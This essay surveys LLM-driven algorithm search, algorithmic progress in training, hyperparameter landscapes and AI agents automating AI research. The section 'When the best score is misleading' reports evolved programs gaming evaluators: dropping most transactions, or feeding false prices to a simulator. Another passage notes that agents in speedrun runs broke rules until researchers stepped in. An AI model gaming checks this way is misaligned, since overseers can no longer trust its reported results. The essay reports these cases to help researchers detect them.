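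*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single run of the Lion search, which started from hand-designed optimizers, took 30,000 evaluations. The paper notes that searches with language models usually evaluate only tens of algorithms. Attempts to break records take more. According to AlphaEvolve's technical report, the system needs thousands of language-model samples, while FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions.

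Language models need fewer attempts because they have learned from existing code which edits are likely to run and which ideas suit which problems. They could learn this by gradient descent because the probability a model assigns to each token of an existing program is differentiable with respect to the model's weights, even though a program's speed is not differentiable with respect to its text. Much of the optimization therefore happens during training and is left out when only the search's evaluations are counted, although one trained model can serve any number of searches.

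Goldie and colleagues compared several ways to produce learning rules for reinforcement learning. In most cases, they first used ES to train a small network that served as the rule. They then trained a second network to imitate the first, or fitted a formula to its outputs. Separately, they had OpenAI's o3-mini propose rules as code. They developed the rules on the simulated Ant or a set of simplified Atari games, and also tested them in other environments.

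The number of inputs made a large difference. For an optimizer that used only the weight, its gradient and running averages, the language model's code did best in both familiar and new environments. For one that also tracked inactive neurons and training progress, about 20 inputs in all, the language model's code failed badly and the ES-trained network worked. Many of the programs the language model proposed for this optimizer did not run. When the task was to replace part of PPO, the language model's rules did worse than the networks did in the training environments, but best in new ones. Those rules stayed close to PPO, which already works on a wide range of tasks.

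The language model also needed a good algorithm to start from, and its optimizers used step sizes tuned separately for each test environment. Each method had only one training run per rule. The language model, o3-mini, is far behind current models, so the exact limit on inputs has probably moved. Still, the results suggest that a language model is a good first choice for improving a known algorithm whose inputs are easy to understand, and that ES suits a learned rule with many unfamiliar numerical inputs, or persistent ES when training runs are long. Training a second network of the same size to imitate a finished one is also worth trying, because it needs no extra simulation and sometimes helped the rule generalize.

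### What AlphaEvolve changed at Google

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication, which made one kernel (a GPU-style routine) in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. If "23% faster" means 23% more work per second, the kernel's running time fell by 19%, so it must have accounted for about 5% of training time. Another search made a version of FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, up to 32.5% faster.

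The largest effect came from a short scheduling rule for Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. By May 2025, Google had used the rule for more than a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. Engineers could read and debug the rule, which would have been harder with a neural network.

AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. It used program search to evolve a gradient-based optimizer, including its loss function and how it initializes the weights, and that optimizer then found the multiplication scheme by gradient descent.

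A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that Google regularly used the system in designing its TPU chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for what to keep in a cache, where earlier work had taken months. It had also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Google Cloud opened AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) and made it generally available in July 2026.

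These gains are valuable whichever part of the system produced them. But neither announcement compares the full loop with just asking the same models many times, so a company deciding what to build needs other evidence.

### Eleven problems in computer systems

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, ran OpenEvolve on 11 problems from research on networks, databases and other computer systems. Most searches made 70 to 400 proposals. Each took at most 12 hours and cost at most $20, not counting the hours or days researchers spent on the prompt and the evaluator.

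One task was to spread the experts of a mixture-of-experts model evenly over GPUs. An open-source program took 540 milliseconds to rearrange them, and an unpublished version from a frontier lab took 19.6 milliseconds. The evolved program took 3.7 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. Like the unpublished version, it sorts the experts by load and deals them out in a zigzag. With loads of 8, 6, 4 and 2, the first GPU gets 8, the second gets 6 and then 4, and the first gets 2, so both carry 10. Dealing in the same order each time would give 12 and 8. The zigzag didn't help when it first appeared in the search, and sometimes made the balance worse. It helped only after later edits applied it at several stages, which is a good reason to keep some programs that don't yet score well.

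Another search produced a policy for running jobs on spare cloud machines, which are cheap but can disappear without warning. The best published policy takes any available machine when a job falls behind schedule, so it can waste time moving between machines that soon disappear. The evolved policy waits if recent availability looks unstable and the deadline allows it. Its savings were 7% higher on average than the published policy's. The search found it at proposal 389 of 400. Starting the search from a simple greedy policy worked better than starting from the published one.

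Other results were weaker. For scheduling database transactions as they arrive, the search only recovered the published algorithm, which the language models had probably seen in training. When the whole batch was known in advance, it found a better schedule, but the paper reports an improvement of 34% in the text and 20% in its summary table. For the GPU task, the speed-up is fivefold in the text but twofold in the table. A method for compressing model weights ended up with similar compression to the existing one but 14.2% worse perplexity.

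Cheng and colleagues recommend program search when the code to be changed is small and self-contained and the tests are reliable and need little compute. A search that needs hundreds of evaluations is impractical if each takes hours on many GPUs. They expect less benefit where an integer programming solver can handle the problem directly, which agrees with the TerpreT results.

### Evolution against repeated sampling

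As in architecture search, the loop needs a random baseline, which here is the same language model writing programs from scratch on the same budget. Researchers often omit it. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which included a random-search baseline with an equal budget.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares simple methods with ShinkaEvolve, an elaborate evolutionary system, on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and showing the model a random selection of its earlier working programs did so on six. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, so the exact counts are uncertain.

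How the researchers posed the problem mattered more than which search method they used. On one inequality, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After they rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found the best-known circle packing in all three runs with the advice and in one of three without it.

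Even a comparison with equal numbers of proposals can be unfair, because an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs and gets longer as the search proceeds. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) measured 16,000 to 39,000 tokens per evolutionary proposal, against 4,000 to 6,000 per independent sample. They compared 600 GPT-5 mini runs of three evolutionary methods with 8,000 independent samples per task. The table shows evolution's best score divided by that of independent sampling, as a range over the three methods.

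| Task | Equal proposals | Equal tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Data transfer between clouds | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| Scheduling for language-model servers | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolution's lead was 5% or less everywhere except on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. On that problem, editing a good program kept producing improvements. The comparison ended while evolution was still improving and sampling had mostly levelled off, so larger budgets would favour evolution. Gains of a few percent or less can also be worth having, such as Google's 0.7%.

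If iteration helps, a simple form of it may be enough. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program so far and asked a language model for 64 or 512 edits of it in each round. With a 20-billion-parameter model, they set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles in a square, in under five hours on eight GPUs. They also beat AlphaEvolve's result on a problem posed by Erdős, but did worse than AlphaEvolve on a problem about sets of integers.

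Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, used a similar keep-the-best method as their baseline. They tested 30 search procedures on 12 combinations of model and problem, generating more than 3.1 million programs. No procedure was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler alternatives. Tree search, which sometimes returns to less explored programs, helped in some cases, especially on the Heilbronn problem.

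Repeated sampling isn't always competitive. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), which evolved programs for managing mobile networks, compared methods at 64 proposals each. Evolution kept improving throughout, while prompting alone gained little after the first few programs. AlphaEvolve also found an arrangement of 593 equal spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions, while the methods in Gideoni and colleagues' test reached at most 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search method either.

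It is sensible to sample programs independently first, then try editing the best one, and add archives or islands only if they beat both with the same number of tokens. Each method needs several runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found that, on the cloud-transfer task, the method with the worst average result from a single run was the best when they kept the top result of 40 runs.

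### Training the proposer during the search

AlphaEvolve leaves its language models' weights unchanged, as *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) points out. EvoTune and TTT-Discover update their models' weights during the search. EvoTune trains its model with reinforcement learning on the programs that an evolutionary search finds, and TTT-Discover adapts its model to the one problem it is working on.

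Training can improve the average program while making the best one worse, much as GRPO raised single-answer accuracy but often lowered the chance that at least one of 16 answers was correct. Beck and colleagues saw this effect when they trained models of 20 to 30 billion parameters with ES during the search. On circle packing, training raised the average score, but ES found its best program in runs with the learning rate set to zero, which perturbed the weights without updating them. Ordinary repeated sampling did better than ES with or without updates, and editing the best program did better still. To bring training closer to the real goal, the researchers also rewarded each perturbed model with the best of eight scores, but ES was still not competitive.

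This is evidence against one way of training the proposer, on a few problems. TTT-Discover still has a slightly better result on the Erdős problem (0.380876 against 0.380898, lower is better). It used a 120-billion-parameter model, while Beck and colleagues used one with 24 billion, so the difference may come from the model rather than the training.

### When the best score is misleading

A search optimizes whatever score the evaluator computes, even if the evaluator has mistakes. In the transaction-scheduling task of Oved and colleagues, the score is 10⁶/(1 + the time needed to run the schedule). The best valid program produced a schedule that took 227 time units and scored 4,386. Another program's schedule took 46 time units and scored 21,277 because it included only 3 of the 300 transactions. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice, but not that all of them appeared.

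Two of that method's 40 runs found this loophole, so someone doing three runs would have had about a 15% chance of seeing it. Once a run finds an exploit, selection spreads it, because later programs are modeled on high-scoring ones. In the worst run, the top 69 programs all used the same exploit. With independent sampling, an exploit can still get the top score, but it doesn't influence the next sample. When Oved and colleagues reran the programs and counted the scheduled transactions, the method's lead over independent sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

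Rerunning a program doesn't always expose an invalid score. In the cloud-transfer task, some programs submitted false prices along with their plans, and the simulator used those prices to calculate the cost, so every rerun gave the same low cost. Only a comparison with the original price data revealed the false prices. A sudden jump in the score is therefore a reason to read the code, and the evaluator should check inputs and completeness separately from performance.

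Noise can produce a misleading winner even when no program exploits the evaluation. If 50 equally good programs each get a score with a random error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 6.7 points too high on average. Gideoni and colleagues found this problem in searches for workflows that call a language model several times to answer mathematics questions. The workflows scored more than 10 points lower on the test questions than on the validation questions, and did worse on the test than a majority vote over several answers. A second, larger evaluation of the top 20% of candidates led to a better choice and cost about half as much as evaluating every candidate that thoroughly.

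Gains can also disappear when the test conditions change. Cheng and colleagues evolved a cloud policy on a single pattern of machine availability, and it did worse on others. The agents' linear-attention design lost most of its retrieval lead on the full test and at a larger scale. Small tests that take little compute make a long search practical, but the best candidates need testing on new data and at the intended scale.

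Searches also stall. Cheng and colleagues describe runs that settled too early on one idea, repeated failed ideas or alternated between contradictory edits. The signs of a stall are a flat best score and a database full of near-copies. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) reports that a language model improving an image classifier's configuration file soon stopped making progress. Restricting the model to structured changes and reducing its role in planning made the search slower at first but better later, because the search was no longer confined to the familiar designs the model tended to propose.

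Restarting a search can work better than continuing it. For one method on the server-scheduling task, Oved and colleagues got the best expected result from 32 runs of 60 proposals each, although they allowed up to 200 per run. With a tenth of the total budget, however, the same method did best with four runs of 196. Gupta and colleagues found that early progress predicted the final score well. They started several search procedures, stopped the weak ones and gave the remaining budget to the others. This worked better than picking one procedure at random or running all of them to the end.

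## Judging how much of AI design lies beyond gradients

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's date for a "singularity" of runaway machine intelligence. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that faster computers aren't enough without much better software, which would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or an equivalent built from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected the understanding to come slowly, because scientists need more specialized knowledge for each further advance as they look deeper into a complex system. In their article, which Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* covered at the time, they called this the complexity brake.

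One reply is that people can build an intelligent system without understanding it. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) made this point the same month, using the example of scanning, which lets people simulate things they can't explain. Gradient descent has since provided a better example. Nobody at Moonshot AI chose the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro or knows what most of them do. The developers only needed an objective and a way to compute how it changes with each weight.

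This reply applies only to the parts of AI design that gradients can optimize. People still choose the architecture, the data, the update rule and the number formats, and if those choices interact, complexity could slow that work much as Allen and Greaves expected. How serious this is depends on how much of AI design consists of such choices, and that share differs depending on whether it is measured in adjustable quantities, compute or progress.

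### Counting quantities and compute

Nearly all the adjustable quantities in a language model are weights. Suppose the training program has 100,000 lines of 50 characters, or 5 million characters. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro would have 560,000 weights for every character. But this count is a poor measure of importance, since changing one character can ruin all the weights.

The share of compute that lies beyond gradients depends on whether one classifies the compute by operation or by purpose. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents looked for a better way to train a small language model. They made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs. Almost all the arithmetic in those runs was the forward and backward passes of gradient descent. But the purpose of the runs was to find a training recipe, and a single run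 takes only about 1.4 GPU-hours, so nearly all the compute was used for search.

Search can take a smaller share of the computation when it reuses trained weights. NVIDIA's architecture search for Nemotron 3.5 Bolt used about 7% of the combined tokens for search and training. The search also used gradients, through a continuous relaxation of the architecture choices.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

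The third measure is how much each change improved training. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses this as a compute-equivalent gain. A method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute has a gain of 10. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had put the total gain in language-model training from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that total from the gains of individual innovations.

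In small models, most of the changes tested, including new activation functions, normalization methods, position encodings and optimizers, gave less than a 2-fold gain each. Combined with the move from LSTMs to transformers, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7-fold. Improvements partly overlap, so a researcher can't calculate their total effect by combining the gains reported in separate papers.

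The move from LSTMs to transformers mattered far more at larger scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated a 352-fold gain from the move.

The second large gain came from changing how developers divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. This rebalancing contributed a factor of 3.7 at the 2023 budget, and everything else together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these by the first gain gives a total of about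 3,360. Because the gains multiply, their shares are calculated from logarithms, which puts the two large changes at 88% of the total.

This is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM about 20 million. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two scaling trends by 25% in either direction, the two changes still accounted for most of the gain, but the figure of 352 could change a good deal. The total is also lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some of the usual assumptions can change such estimates by close to a factor of ten.

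Researchers could not have found either change from derivatives with respect to the weights. Replacing recurrence with attention is a discrete choice. The balance between model size and data is continuous, but researchers found it by fitting curves to the results of many training runs. The switch to attention also made gradients more useful. In a recurrent network, the gradient from a word 1,000 positions back passes through 1,000 steps, whereas attention connects the two positions directly.

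Data selection is another such choice. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) trained combinations of model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With 10¹⁹ operations per run, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model recipes gave a gain of 3.7. The period they studied starts after the move to transformers, so their result doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues. They also note that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that much model research aims to keep training stable at sizes where it would otherwise fail, which a small experiment can't measure. Meta-gradients can also help select data, but only once training is metasmooth.

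Attributing progress to changes between models gives gradient descent no credit, because it trained both the old models and the new ones. Measuring its contribution would require removing it. The closest case is Sarkar and colleagues' integer-only network, which needed about 180 times the GPU-hours of a backpropagated transformer. That figure is only a rough guide, and the gap would probably be larger for a bigger model.

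### Sorting the speedrun records

The NanoGPT speedrun shows small improvements in more detail. Contestants try to train a language model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100 GPUs. They may change almost everything except the data. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the first 21 records, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes, a factor of 15.3.

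The table groups the 20 improvements by their main change. "Architecture" covers what the network computes and how its weights start out, and "numerics" covers precision, software and the division of work among GPUs. The last column again uses logarithms.

| Main change | Records | Combined speed-up | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 11 | 4.9 | 58% |
| Tuning of settings | 3 | 1.5 | 16% |
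| Numerics | 4 | 1.4 | 13% |
| Optimizer | 2 | 1.4 | 13% |

Many records combine several changes, so the boundaries between categories are rough. The biggest borderline case is record 12, which replaced full attention over 1,024 tokens with a more flexible attention routine over 64,000 and cut the time by 30%. If it counts as numerics, architecture's share falls to 45% and numerics' share rises to 27%. The optimizer records introduced and refined Muon.

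*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the work of Gundlach and colleagues, used Claude to classify the records and also found that architecture was the largest category. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists later changes and attributes about 19 seconds of savings to machine-learning ideas and 9 to engineering.

Of these choices, meta-gradients are best suited to tuning continuous settings such as the step size, although a grid search did just as well in Engstrom and colleagues' test. Contestants made the other choices by proposing a change, running it and keeping it if the time fell.

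The speedrun can also favour tricks that work only on small models. Jordan reports that the version from 18 October 2024, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched the baseline's accuracy at 40% of the cost. At the original size, the records from that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the baseline, so most, but not all, of the gain carried over to a model 12 times as large.

### How rough the outer loop is

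Choosing settings by trial works best if similar settings give similar results. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) found that similar settings sometimes give different results. He trained a tiny two-layer network with 272 weights for 500 steps, usually on all its data at once. Each layer had its own step size, and he repeated the training over a fine grid of the two values, colouring each point by whether the loss settled or diverged.

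The boundary between the two regions was fractal, meaning that new detail appeared at every magnification. He zoomed in by a factor of two about 50 times, until he reached the limits of double-precision arithmetic, and found detail across more than ten orders of magnitude. It also appeared with a different activation function, with no activation function, with small random batches, and with a single training example.

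A smooth curve has dimension 1, and a curve intricate enough to fill the plane has dimension 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which found similar boundaries in transformers, cites Sohl-Dickstein's estimates as 1.17 to 1.98, with 1.55 for random batches. Halving the error in the settings halves the share of settings that might fall on the wrong side of a smooth boundary, but reduces that share by only 27% if the boundary has dimension 1.55.

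Such boundaries can arise without a complicated network. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) added cosine ripples to simple losses, much like the rippled bowl of Metz and colleagues. The boundary became fractal once the ripples were strong enough that the loss curved downward in places.

Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are usually close to the boundary where training becomes unstable, so an outer loop that improves them moves towards the rough region. But he observed the fractal structure only at that boundary, and he picked the regions to magnify by hand. With a very small step size for the first layer, training reduces to linear regression and the boundary is not fractal.

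The loss surface is much simpler away from the boundary. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained models with 1,024 random combinations of settings for each of three tasks, which were pretraining a 33-million-parameter language model, fine-tuning a language model and classifying images. Around the best settings, the loss behaved like a quadratic bowl plus normally distributed noise from the random seed. This region covered between a third and a half of the search space.

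The bowl makes the progress of a random search predictable. Without noise, the chance that one trial comes within a gap g of the best possible loss is proportional to g^(d/2), where d is the effective number of settings. Halving the gap therefore takes 2^(d/2) times as many trials, which is twice as many for d = 2 and eight times as many for d = 6. As with evolution strategies, directions that hardly affect the loss don't increase the number of trials needed.

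The two findings are compatible because they concern different scales. Nobody tunes a step size to ten digits, and the noise between random seeds hides detail that fine. But a meta-gradient depends on the slope at a single point, so it can be useless on a surface that trial-and-error search handles easily. The roughness is therefore a good reason to avoid differentiating through a training run, though it is only weak evidence that tuning will fail.

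Good settings also change fairly smoothly with model size. Lourie and colleagues mention μTransfer, a 2021 method for carrying step sizes and initial weights from small models to large ones. Patel and Han tuned the step size at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to predict it for most of their recipes. At one budget, they checked that the predicted step sizes were at or near the best.

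Extrapolation can still fail when the small experiments leave something out. Later researchers traced Kaplan and colleagues' mistaken advice to small models, uncounted embedding parameters and a fixed-length warm-up. Correcting it took more training runs at larger sizes.

### What 10,000 GPUs can test

If the surface is often smooth enough to search, the number of trials becomes the main limit. A hypothetical lab with 10,000 GPUs could run 60,000 trials a day if each took one GPU for four hours, but only about six full-scale runs a year if each took all the GPUs for 60 days.

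| Size of trial | GPU-hours each | Trials per year on the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU for four hours | 4 | 21.9 million |
| 1% of a full run | 144,000 | 608 |
| Full run | 14.4 million | 6 |

The value of the small trials depends on how well they predict the full run. With 60 days of compute, the lab could test 3.6 million ideas in four-hour trials or 100 ideas at 1% of full scale. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 3.6 million will score about 5.1 standard deviations above average in its own trial, and the best of 100 about 2.5.

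The winner's expected advantage at full scale is its advantage in the trial multiplied by the correlation between the trial and the full run. With a correlation of 0.9, the winner of the larger trials is expected to be 2.3 standard deviations above average at full scale. The small trials beat that only if their correlation is above about 0.44. In practice, a lab would screen ideas in small trials and retest the best at larger sizes, but ideas that fail the small trials would never be retested.

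Some important ideas might fail a small-scale test. Suppose a new architecture needs twice as much compute as the old one at 10¹⁸ operations, but its relative efficiency doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. It would break even at 10¹⁹ operations and be eight times as efficient at 10²². A lab that tested it only at 10¹⁸ would reject it. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility and conclude that limits on compute could hold back the discovery of better algorithms as well as their use.

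Interactions between components add a version of the complexity brake. Twenty optional components can be combined in about a million ways, which the lab could test in 17 days of four-hour trials. Testing every combination of thirty would take 49 years. The lab can skip most combinations if the components' effects mostly add up, and Patel and Han found that separate contributions from model and data explained 88% of the variation in their scores. But the gap between 7.9 and 21.7 in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments shows that interactions still matter.

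### Agents that run the trials

Someone also has to decide which trials to run, and AI agents now do much of this work when trials can be scored quickly. They have improved rapidly. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to reproduce 19 known steps of the NanoGPT speedrun, starting each time from the previous record's code, and struggled even with detailed hints.

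By May 2026, agents were setting speedrun records. Prime Intellect used a version in which only the optimizer, initial weights and related settings may change, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. Over two weeks, Claude Opus 4.7 reduced the number to 2,930 and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, against a human record of 2,990. The researchers intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to stop rule-breaking or redirect a search.

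The agents were good at sweeping settings and combining published methods, but neither improved on the baseline when the researchers allowed only new ideas. Some ideas may have needed a longer trial, because the agents didn't always retune the step size when they switched optimizers. The agents also kept adding components and rarely tried removing any. A thorough round of removals saved about 20 steps because some components were doing harm.

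Newer models got further on the same task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 autonomous runs by 18 models. Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps after 8.7 days, closing 81.7% of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, while Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. These percentages imply a human record of about 2,600 steps, so human contributors had also improved well beyond the agents' result from May. On the speedrun's main track, Wang (2026) reported in June that an automated effort had cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34.

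Agents have also changed daily work at the largest labs. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organization were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though compute supply had also grown. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

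People still choose the direction. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

### Research without a quick score

Agents have done worse when nobody can score their work quickly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished conference papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for API use and computing. R&D World reports that the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, with a separate check on GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The papers' original authors then graded the results.

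The agents completed all the engineering without help, but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both papers. The essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes what went wrong. The agents proposed some directions that impressed the experts, then dropped them after tests on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half the API budget unspent. Their own automated reviews found many of the faults the experts found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

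Two papers are a small sample, and the graders, who knew an AI had written the work, may have preferred their own approach. Opus 4.8 is also well behind Fable 5 on the speedrun, so newer models might do better. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) found a related weakness in October. Their agents had to invent a training method to match one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time. These agents could measure their success, so the lack of a score can't be the whole explanation.

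How much this holds back AI progress depends on which improvements matter next. Better data filters are relatively easy to test by training small models on different selections of data, and Patel and Han note that automated researchers could speed up such work. An architecture whose advantage appears only at large scale is much harder to test, because each informative trial takes a lot of compute. Training a model's judgment or character is also difficult, because no simple score captures the goal, even though a small model can be tested quickly.

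Some people close to the work expect these obstacles to be overcome soon. In Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicts that a model could train its own successor from start to finish within a year or two, at least below the frontier. Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause, and has said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes that it already has, based on the evaluation organization METR's report on its investigation of Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the investigation.

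Kapoor and colleagues apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, to research. If AI made half of the work 100 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, progress would be only 1.98 times as fast. For AI to achieve a full doubling, the work it can't speed up must have taken less than half of the time before. For a fourfold speedup, that share must have been below a quarter, so researchers would also have to spend less time waiting for large training runs or learn more from each one.
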